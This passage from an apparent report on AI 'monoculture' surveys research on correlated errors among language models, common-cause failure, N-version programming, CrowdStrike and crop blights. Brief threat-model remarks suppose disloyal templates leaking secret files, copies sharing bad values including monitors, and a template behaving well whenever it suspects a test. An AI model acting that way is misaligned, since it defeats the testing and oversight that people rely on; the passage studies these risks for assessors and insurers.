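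They also expect competition to help, since a firm with new information can find good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. In the three-candidate example, the firm that goes back to its recruiter does find such candidates, but not often enough to make up for its worse first pick.

### Whether it pays to combine models

A buyer who combines several models keeps the whole benefit, unlike a firm whose recruiter also helps a rival. If models differed in useful ways, buyers would have a reason to combine them. Suppose three cheap models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. Taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to 2.8%, and a reseller could sell this service for less than the price of one excellent model.

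*The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Roth, 2026) adapts an idea from finance to propose that simple combinations of models should do little better than the best single model available for the same budget. Roth asks what must be true of the models if this holds. If voting brings little gain, the models' mistakes must fall on a small fraction of questions, and the models must share a large core of hard questions. If sending each question to the most suitable model brings little gain, no model can have a big advantage in a common and easily recognised category of question. And if a reliable judge who picks the best answer from several models adds little, nearly all the models must fail on the same questions, since otherwise the judge could find a correct answer from one of them.

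Roth tested this on quarterly snapshots of commercial language models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The gains from combining models were small, and as the theory predicts, errors were concentrated, the shared cores were large and there was little specialisation. The test may exaggerate the shared core, because every good model would be marked wrong on any question with a faulty answer key. Even so, the result matters when counting templates, because a market can offer many models, trained on different data with different designs, and still give buyers little protection on the hardest questions.

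Combining models can be profitable in other kinds of work. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* examines SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for which a buyer can check whether a proposed fix works. A reseller could undercut the market by splitting a budget between GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2. Separate buyers therefore have a reason to pay for variety when they can easily tell right answers from wrong ones. Much professional work can't be checked so easily, and a buyer may never learn that another template would have done better.

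### Similarity by default and by choice

Copies of one template might be able to act differently when they have a reason to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with an example of two firms that use AI agents to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm has jobs for a quarter of the applicants, and its agent can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different kinds of document, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both study the same kind.

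To find out whether agents would spread out in this way, Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people and 16 language models twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some had only to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner's answer, or to avoid matching it. The researchers call similarity in the absence of any incentive *primary* monoculture, and changes in similarity made in response to an incentive *strategic* monoculture. They measured how often two players gave the same answer:

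| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The copies agreed more when they had an incentive to match and less when they had an incentive to differ, so their similarity is not entirely fixed. When asked for any positive number, the models answered "1" in 5.8% of cases; when they had to match, they answered "1" in 78.8%. But copies that were trying to differ still agreed more often than people who weren't trying to. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies, but still agreed 36% of the time when they had no reason to, well above the human rate. These answers date from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

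The models' written reasoning often contained the right strategy of choosing something obscure. But an argument that leads one copy to an obscure choice can lead another copy to the same one. Random choice avoids this, since two players who each pick a letter of the alphabet at random will match only about 4% of the time. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to write out a long list of answers and then pick one at random, the copies agreed less often. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped, but it made the copies worse at matching when they needed to.

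## Measuring how alike copied minds are

Counting templates shows how concentrated a population is, but not how often its members make the same mistake. Two templates from rival firms can fail on the same cases, and two copies of one template can answer differently if their experiences or instructions differ. An assessor therefore has to give many copies the same cases and compare their answers.

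### From raw agreement to correlated errors

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two minds give the same answer. It mostly reflects how accurate they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree on at least that many. At 50% accuracy the minimum is 25%. Raw agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if their mistakes have nothing in common.

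One measure of similarity is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement on right answers. On questions with four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will match a third of the time. The measure ignores how often both models are wrong, so two models that share only a handful of failures can score 100% if they pick the same wrong option each time.

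A third kind of measure corrects for chance. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions. With independent errors they would both miss about 10, and they would be both right or both wrong on 82% of the test. If they actually miss 50 of the same questions, that figure is 90%. A measure known as error consistency divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

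A score of zero means the models' failures overlap no more than they would by chance, and one means the models fail on exactly the same questions. For two equally accurate models, the score equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, whereas CAPA, Goel and colleagues' measure, counts them as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a model split 51–49 between two answers counts as close to one split 49–51. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. CAPA compares this with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the real pair and errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

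### What a billion copies are worth

Error correlation determines how much an employer gains by asking more copies. Suppose *n* copies estimate the same quantity, each copy's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*. The variance of their average contains *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², all divided by *n*²:

variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

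The average of *m* independent judges would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/*r*. A billion copies with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to two independent judges, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are equivalent to ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first few copies. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are already equivalent to 1.8 judges.

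This number is separate from the effective number of templates, which depends only on population shares. It also measures scatter, not bias. If every copy overestimates every building cost by £1 million, that error won't affect the correlation, and it will remain after the estimates are averaged.

### Repeated answers from one template

Copies of a present-day model come close to the worst case. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning problems matched a reference answer, with ten judgements per item under each of three kinds of prompt. On a test set balanced between right and wrong answers, a model's judgements of the same item correlated at between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgements were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and Zhang and Martinez estimate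 that adding more judgements could not have raised that above two.

Copies can also be nearly unanimous and wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by members of a graduate computer science class. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's fifty answers agreed in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the majority answer was wrong. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the error rate is out of date, but the result shows why an assessor can't treat agreement among copies as confirmation that an answer is right.

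People show a milder version of the same thing. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that averaging many estimates from one person was hardly ever better than averaging two estimates from different people. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which averaging a person's two guesses helped more when the guesses were made three weeks apart. Likewise, averaging might help more with emulations who had worked apart for a while than with copies fresh from the template.

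Expertise has the opposite effect. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had seen on a screen. After practice with feedback, they gained nothing from averaging their own guesses because they gave almost the same answer each time. An employer who copies the most expert candidate may therefore get copies that add little to one another.

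### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from several developers does less to avoid shared errors than it might seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a set of job applications. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that usually had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

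A common origin explained some of the shared errors. On HuggingFace, models from the same company shared wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. But more accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5 points to this agreement, and more if the other model was also accurate. A market that keeps only the most accurate templates may therefore keep those whose mistakes are most alike.

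For the third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description. Kim and colleagues then simulated firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. The comparison overstates the harm, since some of those applicants were presumably unqualified and any competent recruiters would have rejected them.

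The formula for effective judges requires a correlation, and the 60% figure isn't one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

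*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports a similar result for 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models the same kinds of task that Kohli used. The panel was worth about two judges for matching the majority label, and 2.3 to 3.8 for reproducing how the hundred people had divided between the labels. Counting the distinct patterns in the errors instead gave 4.2 to 6.5. They also found that replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones made the panel more varied and slightly more accurate.

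### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Even minds with nothing in common would show some correlation in their errors, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every template gets the easy half of a test right, and each fails independently on half of the hard questions. Each then misses 25% of the test. Two such templates are both wrong on 12.5% of questions, compared with 6.25% if all questions were equally hard. Their error correlation is therefore one third.

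Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed answers from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They applied item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses these to predict how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. Any remaining correlation is agreement that ability and difficulty do not explain. Once Jo and colleagues allowed difficulty to vary between questions, the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

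*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found the same on a larger set of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. A small positive dependence of 0.068 remained among ten models that answered 1,500 new questions. The study deserves less weight than Jo and colleagues' paper because it comes from a small independent group, only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough answers in common, and others can't repeat the whole analysis from the published files.

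The adjustment can hide a real monoculture, however, because it estimates difficulty from the same models it compares. OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, because the method attributed their shared failures to hard questions. As the researchers added other companies' models, a correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as the work of independent minds, so any measurement of excess agreement depends on a choice about what to count as normal.

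The choice has practical consequences. Two populations could each have templates that are wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. In the first, half the questions are hard, and each template independently misses 40% of those. The majority of a large panel would be right almost every time. In the second, every template misses the same 6% of questions and independently misses 15% of the rest. The majority would be wrong on that 6% however many templates voted. An assessor who estimated difficulty from these templates alone would take the 6% for very hard questions and find no excess correlation in either population.

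Models may make the same errors because they are alike or because some items are difficult, and an assessor can tell these causes apart only with evidence from outside the population. Kohli used human labels for this. Nine independent judges as accurate as the models would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, 22 points more than the real panel. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each sentence pair, explained only 7% of this shortfall, or 14% when Kohli sorted the pairs more finely. Kohli also drew panels of ten human labels at random, and these were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three sets of items. Because the draws were independent, the labels were correlated only through differences in difficulty. That correlation works out at 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

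How difficult people find these tasks accounts for part of the correlation between models, but not most of it. The question is still open for the HELM data. On the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found that models clustered by developer rather than by subject, and concluded that some monoculture is real.

### Errors in forecasting

Forecasts of real events avoid the problem of a faulty answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people.

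That comparison is unreliable. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and every forecaster faces the same outcome. If two people guessed independently, with forecasts scattered around 50% by a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. A fair test would calculate individual people's errors on the same questions in the same way.

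In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions and tested every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. They chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more informative than the sizes of the gains.

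### A procedure for an assessor

1. Collect cases from the work the copies will do, with correct answers that don't come from the models under test.
2. Record each full answer, and compare copies in the same context, copies in different contexts, and copies of different templates.
3. Calculate agreement when both are wrong and the chance-corrected error correlation. Convert the correlation into an effective number of judges.
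4. Repeat the analysis with an allowance for difficulty, estimated once from a broad range of models and once from human performance. If the results differ, report both and look for the reason.
5. Ask which cases every template gets wrong, since an average correlation can conceal them.

Quirks of the test can look like shared ignorance. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and found a strong pattern of shared failures that overall skill did not explain. When Ali moved the correct answers to different letters, the pattern followed the letters. Much of it came from one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. The weak pattern that remained depended largely on two pairs of near-duplicate models. Across repeated runs of a single model, failures on different questions were linked only when the questions in a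 run shared a random seed or worked examples. An assessor should therefore rotate the options, give every answer its own seed and check for near-duplicate models.

Using one model to grade another is also risky. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge marks mistakes it shares as correct, and so overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either, since the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two companies.

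Finally, a low correlation is useful only if the judges are also accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread-out estimates, but noise can weaken the correlation without improving the result. For example, suppose the errors in a large clan have a correlation of 0.5, and independent random noise is added to each copy's estimate until its error variance doubles. The correlation falls to 0.25 and the effective number of judges rises from two to four, but the clan's average estimate is no more accurate.

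## Working out the risk that all copies fail together

Two workforces can make the same number of mistakes in a year and still carry very different risks. In one, the mistakes come singly, and colleagues catch most of them. In the other, nothing goes wrong for months, and then every worker makes the same mistake on the same morning. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event or flaw makes many parts fail at the same time. It could happen to a population of copies in at least six ways:

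- The template has a hidden flaw. If a tax accountant misunderstood one pension rule before the scan, so does every copy, and nobody notices until the rule matters.
- An update goes wrong. An owner who retrains a template and replaces every running copy overnight puts the new fault everywhere at once.
- The copies depend on one supplier. Copies of quite different templates stop together if they run in the same data centre and it loses power.
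- One input misleads them all. A forged invoice that convinces one copy will probably convince the others.
- An attacker studies one copy to learn about all. Someone who tricks a human guard has learned about one guard, but a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on the whole clan.
- The copies share bad values. If the original was disloyal, every copy may be, including the copies whose job is to watch the rest.

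A second template may not share the first one's flaws and values, but it does not protect against a power cut in a data centre that both use. An assessor therefore has to count suppliers as well as templates.

Because copies can agree and still be wrong, a supervisor may not notice a shared mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of AI agents, recommends treating unanimous agreement in a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign.

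### The common-cause calculation

Suppose an employer has three copies check every payment, and a fraudulent payment gets through only if all three miss it. Each copy misses 1% of frauds. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fraud with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's misses have a cause that affects all three. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. If each of *n* checkers fails at a rate *q*, the rate at which they all fail is roughly

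P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here βq is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The other term is 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. So about one fraud in a thousand gets past all three checkers, a thousand times the rate if they failed independently.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause, so adding a fourth checker from the same template, or even a hundredth, would hardly reduce it. Training the checkers to make fewer mistakes of their own wouldn't help much either. But halving the number of common-cause failures would halve the joint failure rate.

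A beta factor of 0.1 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.1, which seems low compared with the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine language models. If common causes produced all of a 0.39 correlation, three checkers that each failed 1% of the time would all fail together in about 1 in 250 cases.

When a thousand copies each handle one case, about ten fail on average, with or without a common cause. If the failures are independent, the number almost never exceeds 30. With a beta factor of 0.1, about nine copies usually fail, but on one occasion in a thousand all 1,000 do. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) describes the same pattern in companies whose staff all defer to one AI model. Average losses fall because the model is accurate, but the remaining errors happen at the same time. A manager who watched only the average would think the company had become safer.

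The formula assumes that a common cause affects every copy, but it may affect only 60% of them, and copies with different experience may escape. The formula also needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past breakdowns, but there are no such records for emulations.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A spare pump protects a factory because two pumps seldom wear out on the same day. Software doesn't wear out, and a spare copy contains the same mistakes as the original. Engineers therefore tried N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* states that extra versions help only to the extent that design faults cause independent failures.

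Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each worked alone from the same carefully checked specification to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

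Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If failures were independent, we would expect about 127 such tests given the programs' individual failure rates. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, where we would expect less than one, and eight failed together on two tests.

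About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Students from different universities made the same mistakes. Experience didn't prevent this either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

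Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may mislead almost anyone, and that compilers and tests may catch a programmer's individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. A market in templates could have the same effect. If employers reject every template with an unusual weakness, the remaining templates may be those whose weaknesses nobody tests for, and they may share those weaknesses.

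Knight and Leveson's results for pairs of programs show how much the value of a second template can vary. Version 8 failed on 323 tests, and version 20, written at the other university, failed on every one of them, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 tests, about a third of version 20's 936 failures, so that pairing would have helped a good deal. Version 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it and version 6 failed together only 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. An employer choosing a backup should therefore look at where a template fails as well as how often.

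A backup is useful only if somebody can tell when it is needed. Knight and Leveson mention two systems that treated disagreement between programs as the warning. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Neither arrangement can detect a fault that makes both programs give the same wrong answer, and both need a safe way to stop.

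The experiment used students and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that an engineer may need more versions than the independence formula suggests, not that extra versions are useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

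Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. This limits what an employer can learn about a group of templates by testing them. To be 95% sure that three checkers fail together less than once in a million cases, an assessor would need about three million realistic tests without a joint failure. About three thousand such tests would rule out a joint failure rate of one in a thousand, so an assessor can at least detect a large common cause if the tests include whatever triggers it.

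Interest in the method has returned because language models make extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was when 27 students wrote them.

### Windows worms and the CrowdStrike update

The closest precedent for a market dominated by one template comes from computer security. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. They cited estimates that Windows accounted for 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, and that its overall share exceeded 97%. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread rapidly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses.

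Geer and colleagues distinguished the protection that comes from spare machines from the protection that comes from different kinds of machine. Spares protect against random faults, such as a broken disk, but do little against a worm, which can infect them too. Society needs a mix of machines to limit the damage from a worm, just as a farmer needs several crops to avoid losing everything to one blight. Likewise, a company that keeps a million copies in reserve is prepared for a fire in a data centre but not for a flaw in the template.

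The report's publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case. The analyst Michael Gartenberg replied in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that any popular system attracts attackers. Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses when Apple's market share was larger, and other systems would become targets too if they grew. This is a good reason to doubt that variety would reduce the number of attacks. But variety would still limit how far one attack can spread, since a worm that works on only one of ten equally common systems can infect at most a tenth of the machines.

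Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @stake over the report. According to EDRi, a digital rights group, the company said he had released it without approval. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft was adding "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. Scrambling makes copies of a program differ in ways that matter to an attacker but not to the user, and it leaves any error in the program's logic unchanged.

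A monoculture can fail without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million devices (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). The affected organisations had installed the software for protection, and were paying partly for its ability to update every machine quickly. Many of the machines crashed on startup and could not download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

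### Why insurers care about shared weaknesses

*The AI resilience challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, uses the CrowdStrike outage as an example, though the outage had no direct connection with AI. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries.

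Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) describes a report that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even though no common supplier has broken down. According to the article, this similarity may become visible only when complaints, claims and lawsuits pile up at different companies.

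The report sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. The zone at the other extreme contains systemic losses whose size and causes are very hard to determine in advance. The largest of these may need schemes shared with governments, like those for terrorism and natural disasters. Losses from a hidden flaw in a template that did a third of the world's work would presumably fall in this zone.

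The evidence consists of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The study therefore gives an informed account of what could go wrong, but no value for β.

Insurers, unlike individual employers, nevertheless have a reason to look for common causes of failure. An insurer that covers a thousand firms relies on only a few of them claiming at once. If all the firms employ copies of one template, a single flaw could bring a thousand claims. Geography would not limit the damage as it does with a flood, because users of a widely adopted model may be anywhere. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re emphasises this difference in a white paper covered by Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI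 model failures*. Zurich names rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. It advises companies to find out what their suppliers depend on, and to test whether they can override the AI, switch to another system or keep critical work going during a disruption.

### When more templates add danger

Each new template can be a backup for the others, but it could also be dangerous itself. Suppose every template has a 2% chance of being dangerous, meaning that its copies would do serious harm given the opportunity. With one template, there is a 2% chance that the whole population is dangerous. With twenty equally common templates, each independently having that 2% chance, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance that most of them are dangerous is only about three in a hundred trillion.

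That last figure is right only if the templates fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason to doubt. The right-hand column below shows the results if a tenth of each template's 2% risk comes from a cause common to all twenty, such as a flaw in how everyone trains templates.

| Dangerous templates needed to cause the harm | One template in use | Twenty, independent | Twenty, a tenth of the danger common |
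|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 33% | 31% |
| Two of twenty | 2% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Three of twenty | 2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| More than half | 2% | almost zero | 0.2% |

On average, 2% of copies are dangerous in every column. Twenty templates are worse than one if a tenth of the population is enough to cause the harm, but better if it takes 15% or more. With a common cause, variety makes a dangerous majority ten times less likely, which is a large gain but far smaller than if the templates failed independently.

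An assessor must therefore decide which harms require many copies to fail and which require only a few. If twenty templates staff a hospital and one is incompetent, the other nineteen can take over its patients. But if all twenty can read a secret file, one disloyal template is enough to leak it, and each new template with access makes a leak more likely.

An employer can sometimes turn the second kind of harm into the first. Suppose the file opens only when copies from three different templates approve. A leak then requires three disloyal templates, and its probability falls from 33% to at most 0.7%. The same rule would not reduce the risk in a population with one template, because all three copies would have the same loyalties.

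### What uniformity makes easier

A uniform population has a safety advantage. When an owner traces a mistake to the template and corrects it, every new copy benefits, whereas a firm with a thousand human employees would have to retrain them one by one. The advantage is greatest for present-day AI models, whose copies all start from the stored file. An emulation that had worked for ten years would not change when its owner corrected the template, and replacing it would mean losing that experience.

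Running many copies of one template also reveals rare flaws sooner. Suppose a billion copies each do one task a day, and a flaw causes one failure in a million tasks. It will cause about a thousand failures on the first day, enough for someone to see a pattern. If a thousand templates shared the work equally and each had a different flaw with the same failure rate, there would still be about a thousand failures, but only about one from each flaw. Large numbers help reveal flaws that cause failures at random, but not flaws triggered by a particular event, such as a market crash, because those cause no failures until the event happens.

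An update meant to repair the copies can make them all fail together, as CrowdStrike's customers found. An owner can reduce this risk by updating 1% of the copies, waiting, and then updating the rest. A fault in the update that appears during the wait affects only that 1%, though the other copies keep the old flaw for longer.

Testing may be the strongest argument for having few templates. Suppose thorough testing and repair cuts the chance that a template is dangerous from 2% to 0.2%, but society can do this for only one template. If everyone used that template, there would be a 0.2% chance that the whole population was dangerous. With twenty untested templates, if a tenth of each one's 2% risk came from a cause shared by all of them, the chance of a dangerous majority would also be 0.2%, but the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 31%. On these figures, the single template is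 the better choice. But the tenfold improvement depends on testers being able to find the danger. A disloyal template might behave well whenever it suspected a test, in which case testing might leave the original 2% risk almost unchanged.

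## What crop failures and asexual species show

Nobody has yet seen a workforce of copied minds fail, but farmers have grown genetically identical plants on a huge scale for more than a century. A potato plant grown from a piece of tuber is a clone of its parent, and so is a banana plant grown from a shoot. Each variety is in effect a template with millions of copies. Writers who warn against monoculture usually cite three disasters, in potatoes, maize and bananas.

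### The Irish potato

The Lumper was a watery, tasteless potato that reached Ireland from Scotland in the early 1800s. According to Ó Gráda's *The Lumper Potato and the Famine*, it spread because it yielded more than its rivals, grew in poor soil and was reliable. Potato blight, caused by *Phytophthora infestans*, arrived in 1845 and destroyed about a third of that year's crop, nearly all of the next year's and most of the 1848 harvest. In *Ireland's Great Famine*, Ó Gráda puts the death toll at about one million, or one person in eight.

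Ó Gráda thinks historians have overstated the Lumper's dominance, though people often blame the famine on reliance on that single variety. In the 1940s, people telling folklore collectors about the famine still named Thistlewhippers, Millers' Thumbs and many other potatoes. All the other common varieties succumbed to the blight too.

DNA from 11 dried samples of infected 19th-century leaves helps explain why. In *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013) found no sign in these plants of *R3a*, a gene that lets a potato detect the blight. Breeders added it from a wild relative only in the early 20th century, and blight strains that evade it appeared later. Irish farmers had many potato varieties, but the varieties were all similarly vulnerable to blight.

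The loss of the crop does not fully explain the deaths either. Potatoes failed across Europe in the 1840s, and people died in the Low Countries and parts of Germany, but nowhere on Ireland's scale. The poorest third of the Irish ate almost nothing but potatoes, four to five kilograms a day for a grown man, and could not afford other food when the crop failed. Ó Gráda also blames the government, which was determined to spend little.

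### The maize blight of 1970

To produce hybrid maize seed, a company plants two parent lines side by side and must stop the seed-bearing rows from pollinating themselves. Workers used to pull off the tassels by hand to prevent this. In the 1960s, companies saved most of that labour by using plants that made no working pollen. The trait came from "Texas" cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and maize inherits it from the mother plant. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, an estimated 85 to 90% of American maize had Texas cytoplasm by 1970.

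One gene in this cytoplasm, T-*urf13*, makes the plants male-sterile. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* notes that the gene also makes them sensitive to certain fungal toxins. This sensitivity did no harm while southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease. Then Race T, a new strain of the blight fungus, appeared. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* explains that, unlike the milder strain, Race T produces one of those toxins.

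Race T spread through Florida and neighbouring states from late February 1970 and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Some fields lost nearly their whole crop, and Bauer reports that blight and drought together cut the total harvest by about 700 million bushels from a forecast of 4.8 billion, or about 15%.

Seed companies had bred the Texas cytoplasm into many parent lines, so a count of hybrids would have made the crop look varied. The effective number of cytoplasms was only 1.2 to 1.3, counting all the normal kinds as one.

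The weakness also came with the trait that companies wanted. Something similar had happened with oats, where a gene that protected against crown rust left the plants open to Victoria blight. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* reports that the oat gene and the Texas cytoplasm had each been in use for less than 30 years when the epidemics struck. Similarly, employers who choose a template for copying because it follows instructions readily may get one that a stranger can easily command.

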